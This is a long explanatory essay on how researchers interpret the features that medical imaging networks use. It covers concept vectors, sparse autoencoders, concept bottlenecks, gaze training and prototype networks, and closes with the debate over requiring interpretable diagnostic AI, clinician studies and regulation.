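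In practice, matching a network's features to measured statistics can be imprecise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Activation Maps with Hand-crafted Radiomics Features*, studied MRI scans of 100 young patients with craniopharyngioma, a benign brain tumour. They trained two networks to predict whether the tumour would grow back after treatment, one on 66 measured statistics and the other, a convolutional network, on the images. They conclude that the convolutional network's feature maps correlated with the tumour's shape, its brightest and darkest values and its texture. But they give no correlation coefficients, and they seem to have matched the maps to the statistics by eye.

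The tumour's shape was almost certain to appear in the maps, because the researchers had given the network an outline of the tumour as part of its input. Texture could have predicted regrowth by indicating the age of the scanner. The scans spanned 30 years, and the tumour grew back in all 12 patients treated with photons but in only 12 of the 88 treated with protons. This explanation would require the photon patients to have tended to have older scans.

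Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the network uses the statistic, since both may depend on something else, such as the size of the tumour. Testing 66 unrelated statistics at the usual 5 per cent threshold would also produce about three false matches.

Measurements can also show how much is still undescribed. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises earlier work in which the same researchers chose measurements from clinical knowledge instead of from a network's pictures. The angles of the vessels, the shape and position of the disc and the colours around it together predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. Green and blue values were higher in women's eyes, which fits the darker ring in men. The AUC of 0.78 is well below the 0.97 of the best networks, though the two results come from different groups of people.

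### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a way of testing a feature from examples, so the feature doesn't need a name. Suppose researchers have 100 photographs with a dark ring around the disc and 100 without. They run all of them through the network and record h, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each one. They then train a simple linear model to separate the two groups. Its weights form a direction v, which shows how the numbers differ when the ring is present. The network's sensitivity to the ring in a particular photograph is

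$$\nabla_h S \cdot v$$

where ∇<sub>h</sub>S lists how much the score S would change with each number in h. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and ∇<sub>h</sub>S is (3, 1), the sensitivity is 2.6, so the ring raises the score for "male". If ∇<sub>h</sub>S is (4, −3), the sensitivity is zero. The network then encodes the ring without using it, at least for small changes in that photograph.

The chest X-ray experiment by Kim, Kim and colleagues, in which removing heart failure from the embeddings did more harm than removing race, supports the idea. But the procedure always returns a direction, whether or not the examples have anything in common. The last layer in Delavari and colleagues' network receives 4,096 numbers per image. With so many numbers, a linear model can nearly always separate 200 photographs perfectly, even into random groups, so researchers have to compare the result with vectors from random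 groups. The examples with and without the feature must also be alike in other respects. If most of the photographs with dark rings came from one camera, v would partly represent the camera.

Researchers also have to find the examples. For a feature that nobody can see, they could use original photographs as one group and their counterfactuals as the other, but any fault in the generator would then affect the vector.

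### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for features without needing examples of them. In *Beyond Explainability*, a commentary for radiologists, Khosravi explains that a network can represent more features than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units. The same unit in a chest X-ray network might then respond to both a pneumothorax and an effusion, so single units are not very informative.

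A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity, h, from a long list of components, most of which are zero for any one image. Training reduces

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The columns of D are the directions of the components, z contains their strengths, and λ is the penalty per unit of strength. Suppose that two units represent three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and that the units' activity is (0.7, 0.7). The third feature at a strength of 1 reproduces this activity with a penalty of λ. The first two, each at a strength of 0.7, reproduce it equally well but with a penalty of 1.4λ, so the autoencoder selects the third.

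That is usually a sensible choice, but it would be wrong for an image that contained the first two. The penalty also removes weak features. For a component that doesn't overlap with any other, the best strength is the true one minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ at 0.4, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.8 and a true strength of 0.15 becomes 0. A feature that is weak in the layer under study could therefore affect the network's answer and still be missing from the list.

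The method returns a list of components and the strength of each in every image. According to Khosravi, components in medical imaging models can correspond to diseases, parts of the body and hidden confounders. But his worked example comes from a language model, so it doesn't show how well the method finds such components in models that read scans.

### Forcing a feature into a familiar word

Once researchers have a picture or a component, they usually try to name it. They might look at the 20 images in which a component is strongest, or have a language model describe them. Suppose all 20 show a chest tube, so they name the component "chest tube". If the component is active in 1,000 images and only 300 of them contain a tube, the name fits less than a third of the images that activate it. If another 1,700 images contain a tube without activating the component, the presence of a tube is also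 a poor predictor of its activity. The component might really respond to a faint texture that one portable machine produces and that is strongest in images of the sickest patients, who tend to have tubes.

A language model can check far more images than a person, but it is likely to have the same weakness. It has learned to describe scans largely from words that doctors already use, so the closest word it has for an unfamiliar feature may be a poor one. Khosravi points out that researchers can compare a component for "pneumothorax" with radiologists' own labels. That check isn't available for a feature that radiologists have never labelled.

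The retinal study shows that a vague name for a feature can fit measurements that contradict a more precise one. Delavari and colleagues read the thick tubes in the "male" pictures as a sign that men have more prominent and thicker vessels. In the 400 photographs, men's vessels were about 2 per cent longer in total than women's but covered the same share of the retina, 14.5 per cent, so on average they were slightly thinner, if anything. "More prominent" still sounds right because men's vessels have more branches, but thickness was the most obvious thing in the pictures.

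Names also influence what researchers look for. Delavari and colleagues sorted what they saw into two categories, the vessels and the optic disc. They acknowledge that this left out the macula, the area that provides sharp central vision, where earlier studies had found signs of a difference.

*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (2020) argues that established ideas limit the features experts propose. One alternative is anomaly detection, in which software flags whatever departs from normal images. But Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that current versions work best on high-contrast structures with clear edges. Those are the structures a doctor is most likely to have noticed already.

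It is safer to give a new component a number at first, rather than a name, and to show a random sample of images from every level of its activity. If a proposed name is accurate, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict which new images activate the component.

### Changing the feature to test the description

A description such as "the network recognises men by the dark ring" means that the ring causes some activity in the network and that this activity affects the answer. Researchers can test each claim by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

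Suppressing a component tests the second claim. Khosravi describes an experiment in which a language model was given the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its answer was disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When researchers suppressed the component they had labelled "preeclampsia", the model shifted towards a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, and its answer changed to loss of appetite. This shows that the component affected the answer, and because the change made medical sense, it also supports the label.

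Suppressing a component may not show whether researchers have named an unfamiliar feature correctly. Suppressing one called "chest tube" might lower the network's score for pneumothorax even if the component responds to the image texture produced by a particular machine. To test the name, researchers have to edit the image, for example by removing the tube and leaving the texture, then doing the reverse, and see which edit stops the component from responding.

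For the dark ring, they could brighten it in photographs of men by 3 greys, the average difference between the sexes. As a control, they could brighten an equally large ring elsewhere on the retina. If S is the score for "male", the effect of the ring is

$$\big[S(x) - S(x_{\text{ring}})\big] - \big[S(x) - S(x_{\text{control}})\big] = S(x_{\text{control}}) - S(x_{\text{ring}})$$

A clearly positive average over many photographs would show that the network uses the ring's brightness. Darkening the ring in photographs of women should have the opposite effect. To find out how much the ring matters, researchers could give it the same brightness in every photograph and measure how far the AUC falls. If it fell only from 0.73 to 0.72, the description would be correct but would leave most of the network's performance unexplained.

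Delavari and colleagues did not report a test of this kind. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) credits their research with revealing the AI behaviours that distinguish female from male retinas, but they confirmed only differences between men's and women's eyes. Their network may use the ring and the branching vessels, or it may hardly use them, even though its pictures led the researchers to these real differences. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, finds a similar gap in the wider field. It describes the usual visual explanations as associative rather than causal, and calls for counterfactual tests and blinded checks by clinicians.

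## Should networks be made to use the features that doctors use?

It is hard to find out which features a trained network uses, so some researchers try to control them in advance. They penalise a network for relying on the wrong part of an image, train it with data on what radiologists looked at, or make it describe the image in medical terms before it gives a diagnosis. Others think that whether doctors use a network should depend on its proven accuracy, whatever features it uses.

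### Penalising evidence outside the outline

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss that training reduces:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\ln \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\ln \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if image n belongs to class k and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the network's probability for that class. In the second term, A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if pixel d of image n lies outside the expert's outline and 0 if inside. This term grows when a slight change to an outside pixel x<sub>nd</sub> would alter the probabilities. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties.

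Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55 per cent of the test images right. A network penalised for using the square got about 96 per cent right, the same as a network trained on digits without squares.

Under this formula, a network can reduce the penalty for an outside pixel either by ignoring the pixel or by becoming less certain of its prediction. With two classes, the penalty is (1 − 2p)²g², where g is the pixel's effect on the score before the score is converted to the probability p. The penalty is therefore zero at p = 0.5, however large g is.

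Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tried this penalty and some alternatives on chest X-rays. In one task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90 per cent of the ill patients in the training set came from a Spanish collection and 10 per cent from the NIH. The test set reversed these shares. In the other task, detecting pneumonia, they linked the disease to the direction of the X-ray beam in the training set and reversed the link in the test set. They also trained and tested networks on data without these links. The table gives the AUCs.

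| Training method | Heart, no link | Heart, link reversed | Pneumonia, no link | Pneumonia, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Ross penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

GradMask penalises the network when pixels outside the marked region affect the difference between the two classes' scores. ActDiff shuffles those pixels in a copy of the X-ray and penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the original and the copy.

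The Ross penalty did not help in either task. ActDiff kept the pneumonia network from failing when the link was reversed, but lowered its AUC when there was no link. Where it helped, the heatmaps' average overlap with the radiologists' boxes around the disease fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Viviano and colleagues now doubt that heatmaps can be used to tell whether a network will fail elsewhere. Heatmaps are themselves imperfect, so the network may have changed in a way that they didn't show. The heart experiment was also a crude test of expert guidance, because its "outline" was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

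Newer methods move the heatmaps much further. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) used 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. Its penalty is the share of the strongest Grad-CAM evidence for each abnormality that falls outside that abnormality's boxes. For a convolutional network, the share of the whole heatmap inside the boxes rose from 14 to 62.5 per cent. Three transformers improved by similar amounts.

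The diagnoses changed less. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when images with a finding are ranked ahead of the rest, rose by 0.034 to 0.069 for three of the networks and fell by 0.004 for the fourth. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images.

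They caution that better-placed heatmaps aren't direct evidence that the network's reasons have changed. Each cell of a Grad-CAM map depends on a wide area of the image, so a network could satisfy the penalty by carrying information from the edge of the X-ray into the cells over the lesion.

Batchuluun and colleagues also report better diagnoses after penalizing their network for using evidence outside the lungs and for relying too much on shape, texture or brightness. The F1-score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But they seem to have added altered copies of some X-rays before dividing the images into training and test sets, so the training set may have contained near-copies of test images. They also didn't test the network on images from a hospital left out of training.

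### Training on radiologists' gaze

Drawing outlines takes time, whereas an eye tracker can record where radiologists look while they work. In *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists and three trainees read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. The researchers darkened the parts of each X-ray that the reader had not looked at and trained networks to grade the severity of lung disease from these darkened images. They then retrained only the final layers on the unaltered X-rays.

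The F1-score on 2,897 other X-rays from the same health system rose by 7.5 percentage points with the gaze of all eight readers. It rose by an average of 1.9 points with one reader's gaze, which may be due to chance. A single reader's gaze left only about a fifth of the image visible, so it probably hid some useful evidence.

| Training | AUC, international COVID-19 collection | AUC, subset of the Boston X-rays |
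|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average) | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Eight readers | 0.730 | 0.682 |

The networks that used all eight radiologists' gaze did clearly better on one outside collection, but their small lead on the other was not statistically significant. The radiologist whose gaze helped most on the original collection ranked last of the eight on both outside collections. Convolutional networks gained most, and one of the two transformers got worse.

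Gaze may not have caused these gains. The networks without gaze kept their pretrained weights and learned only new final layers, whereas the networks with gaze first had every layer retrained on X-rays. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of gaze from that of the retraining. Retraining every layer on the same X-rays with randomly placed dark areas would have been a fairer comparison.

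### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces the diagnosis through a list of named signs. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, writes the calculation as

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

where g turns the image x into a probability for each sign and f works out the diagnosis from those probabilities alone, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose g gives a breast lesion 0.9 for a spiky edge and 0.2 for a shadow behind it, and f multiplies these by 2 and 1 and subtracts 1.5. The sum is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 per cent probability of cancer. A doctor who sees that the edge is smooth can change the 0.9 to 0, and the probability drops to 21 per cent.

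The review calls such corrections a key advantage, though someone has to label every sign in the training images. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that correcting signs by hand doesn't consistently improve results on images unlike the training ones.

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used language models to avoid labelling images by hand. One was given medical articles and generated 150 questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a hazy area in the lung. Another extracted the answers from radiologists' reports, and simple classifiers learned to predict those answers from the images. A final penalty encouraged each sign to count for or against a diagnosis in the direction a language model had predicted.

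They tested the system, KnoBo, on five chest X-ray tasks and five skin tasks in which the diagnosis was correlated during training with something irrelevant, such as the patient's sex or the hospital. The second test reversed this correlation. They also used ordinary datasets with no artificial correlation. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. Guessing would score 50 in the first two columns for each kind of image.

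| | X-ray, same tie | X-ray, tie reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, same tie | Skin, tie reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Transformer also trained on the signs | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo avoided the worst failures and lost nothing on ordinary X-rays, though it lost six points on ordinary skin images. The transformer in the middle row learned from the same signs but could base its diagnosis on any of its internal features. It did nearly as well as KnoBo on X-rays with the tie reversed, so most of the improvement there came from learning the signs, and less from forcing the diagnosis to depend on them.

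The 150 probabilities in KnoBo's bottleneck must still have conveyed which hospital an X-ray came from. A network that used only signs of disease would do about equally well whether the tie held or was reversed, but when the tie was between the NIH and Stanford, KnoBo scored 91.6 per cent if it held and 52.3 if it was reversed. A score labelled "hazy area" can be slightly higher for X-rays from one hospital's machines, and a weighted sum of many such scores can add up the differences. Two medical students who reviewed a sample of the X-ray questions rated them 3.7 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.8 for whether someone could check the answer in the image.

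### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images, much as a doctor might say that a lesion resembles an earlier case. In the original design, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in *This Looks Like That* (2019), the similarity is

$$s = \ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where d is the distance between the network's internal descriptions of the two parts and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A close match with d² = 0.1 scores about 2.4, and a poor one with d² = 4 scores 0.2. The diagnosis is a weighted sum of these scores.

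*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a network of this kind, IAIA-BL, on mammograms from 207 women in one outside group and 58 in another. The network classifies the edge of a mass and uses that to estimate whether the mass is cancer. On both outside groups, it and ordinary networks became worse at classifying edges. Its AUC for cancer fell less, and the margins of error overlapped at all sites, so the study is too small to establish whether the design generalizes to new sites better or worse than an ordinary network. Moffett and colleagues, who include Rudin, describe the study as the first external validation of an inherently interpretable deep network for classifying lesions.

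The comparison with past cases may also be less informative than it looks. The distance d measures how far apart two lists of numbers are, and the lists may be close because both images contain the same scanner noise. A doctor shown the pair would probably notice only that the masses look alike.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't need any medical annotation. At each step the program finds the small change δ to each image that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

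$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

If the changes can move each pixel by up to half a grey level, they can erase a disease pattern that brightens 10,000 pixels by half a level each, but they remove only about 1 per cent of the contrast of a nodule that is 40 levels brighter than its surroundings. The network therefore learns to rely on strong, visible patterns, and its gradients tend to trace shapes that people recognise. It stops using faint patterns, whether they come from a disease or a scanner. Bold white letters in the corner of an X-ray would survive the changes as easily as the nodule, so the network could still rely on them.

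Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tested this on X-rays, CT and MRI in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training and dual batch normalization*. Six radiologists found the heatmaps of adversarially trained networks more meaningful than those of ordinary ones. Such training often lowers accuracy, but the networks were as accurate as ordinary ones when they had large datasets and separate internal scaling for altered and unaltered images. The researchers also checked their results on 22,433 X-rays from outside the training data. The radiologists' ratings measure whether a heatmap is plausible, and a network with plausible heatmaps can still use a visible shortcut.

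### The right place and the wrong feature

Most of these methods control where a network finds its evidence more tightly than which features it uses there. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* points out that a heatmap on the edge of a lung nodule doesn't show whether the network used spikes, lobes, irregularity or texture, so a penalty based on that heatmap can't distinguish them either. Viviano and colleagues similarly note that their methods don't address confounders inside the outline.

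In the mammogram study, for example, IAIA-BL still responded to the relevant parts of the masses at the outside hospitals, and Moffett and colleagues conclude that its interpretability was maintained. But it was worse at recognising the edges of the masses there.

An outline of the lesion can also exclude a legitimate sign. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) ties 16 standard signs to zones of the image. It uses the lesion for signs such as shape and edge, and a separate zone for the shadow or bright streak that some lesions produce in the tissue behind them. A penalty on everything outside the lesion would discourage a network from using that shadow, even though radiologists use it.

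Changing the image gives developers more control over the feature. Makino and colleagues' networks learned to do without fine detail when they trained on blurred mammograms, and cropping images reduced the encoding of race slightly at one hospital. Developers can also make a sign that doctors use easier to detect. Alahmadi and Hasan (2025), in *Human-like Visual Computing Advances Explainability and Few-shot Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, coloured heart tracings according to the length of an interval that doctors measure. The colouring raised a network's accuracy on single heartbeats from 81 to 89 per cent when the network had one example of each class to learn from. The recordings came from only 22 people, and the method works only for a sign that somebody already knows how to measure.

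### Rudin, London and Ghassemi

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation added afterwards can't be fully faithful to the network, because one that matched it exactly would make the network unnecessary. She also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, arguing that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. One rule she proposes would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well.

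D'Amour and colleagues' experiments support her premise that many networks can fit the same data. It is harder to establish whether one of them is interpretable when the data are images than when they are tables of patient records, where each column already has a meaning. KnoBo's results support her view on X-rays but not on skin images. Leakage is another difficulty, because a model can look interpretable and still use information about which hospital an image came from.

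The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and later found that they didn't work. London concludes that doctors should ask for careful evidence of a system's accuracy for a specified use, and that insisting on interpretability could deprive patients of more accurate diagnoses.

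London's comparison with drugs has a weakness. A new scanner doesn't change how aspirin works in a patient's body, but it can immediately cause a network to fail if the network relied on a pattern produced by the old scanner. London could reply that the hospital should retest the network after every such change. That works only if the hospital knows which changes matter, and it may not know if nobody has recognised the feature the network uses.

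Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam share Rudin's distrust of added explanations but draw a conclusion closer to London's. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that present methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. With a heatmap, the doctor still has to guess what the network found in the marked area, and people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for themselves. They think explanations have some use in helping developers find faults, but would rely mainly on thorough validation on varied groups of patients.

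Validation can't expose a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as using a chest tube to identify a pneumothorax. Someone has to suspect that shortcut before they think of testing the network on patients without a tube, and a heatmap or a list of named signs can prompt that suspicion. Ghassemi and her colleagues' position allows this use because developers would be the ones examining the heatmap or list.

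### Do explanations help doctors catch a biased network?

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read case histories with chest X-rays and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which marked areas irrelevant to the disease when the prediction was biased.

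Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each kind of prediction changed that.

| AI predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased predictions, a difference that may be due to chance. Most participants didn't know beforehand that such systems could be biased, so training might improve the result. The participants were hospital clinicians, and few read X-rays as their main work.

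*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice about chest X-rays to 220 physicians, most of them radiologists. One marked the relevant part of the X-ray, and the other compared the X-ray with typical examples, roughly as a prototype network does. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time with the marked region and 85.3 per cent with the examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, so neither kind of explanation stopped most physicians from following it.

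Explanations in doctors' own terms may mainly raise confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues built a system that named the signs a dermatologist would look for and marked where they were. Clinicians trusted it more than an AI that gave no explanations and were surer of their diagnoses, but they were not clearly more accurate with it. Whether the added trust helps or harms depends on whether the system is right.

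All three studies asked clinicians to judge one case at a time. A bias towards pneumonia in older patients is hard to notice in a single 85-year-old who may well have pneumonia. Someone who reviewed a thousand predictions together would be much more likely to notice it, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What American and European law require

Neither American nor EU law requires a diagnostic network to use features that a person can recognise. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but not software that analyses medical images. Makers of such software must show that their product is reasonably safe and effective or, for most devices, substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The EU's medical device rules likewise require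 clinical evidence of safety and performance. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations, because high-risk systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and a developer could plausibly meet them by providing clear instructions and stating the system's known error rates and limits. Article 86 gives some people a right to have a decision explained, but it doesn't cover diagnosis from scans.

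### Facts and acceptable risk

Experiments could settle several parts of the dispute. Rudin and London disagree about how often an interpretable network would be less accurate than an uninterpretable one. Researchers can measure this by training both kinds on the same images and testing them at the same outside hospitals. Experiments could also show how often validation misses a dangerous shortcut, whether doctors who learn about biased systems catch more errors, and how useful the signals that doctors miss are. Columbia University's eye researchers plan to train networks on experts' eye movements, but they also say that disagreement between networks and experts could reveal new signs of disease. If the training removes that disagreement, researchers could miss those signs.

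Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In Yang and colleagues' X-ray tests, the ordinary transformer got 7 more answers in a hundred right than KnoBo while the misleading link held, and about 42 fewer when it was reversed. If those were the only two possibilities, the transformer would be more accurate on average as long as the chance of a reversal was below about one in seven. Real hospitals seldom reverse a link completely, so the true figures would be less extreme, but researchers could estimate them. Even with those estimates, people could disagree about whether a hospital should accept a small risk of a network that is nearly always wrong to get a few more correct diagnoses in ordinary use, and about how much accuracy a patient should give up so that a doctor can check the network's reasons.
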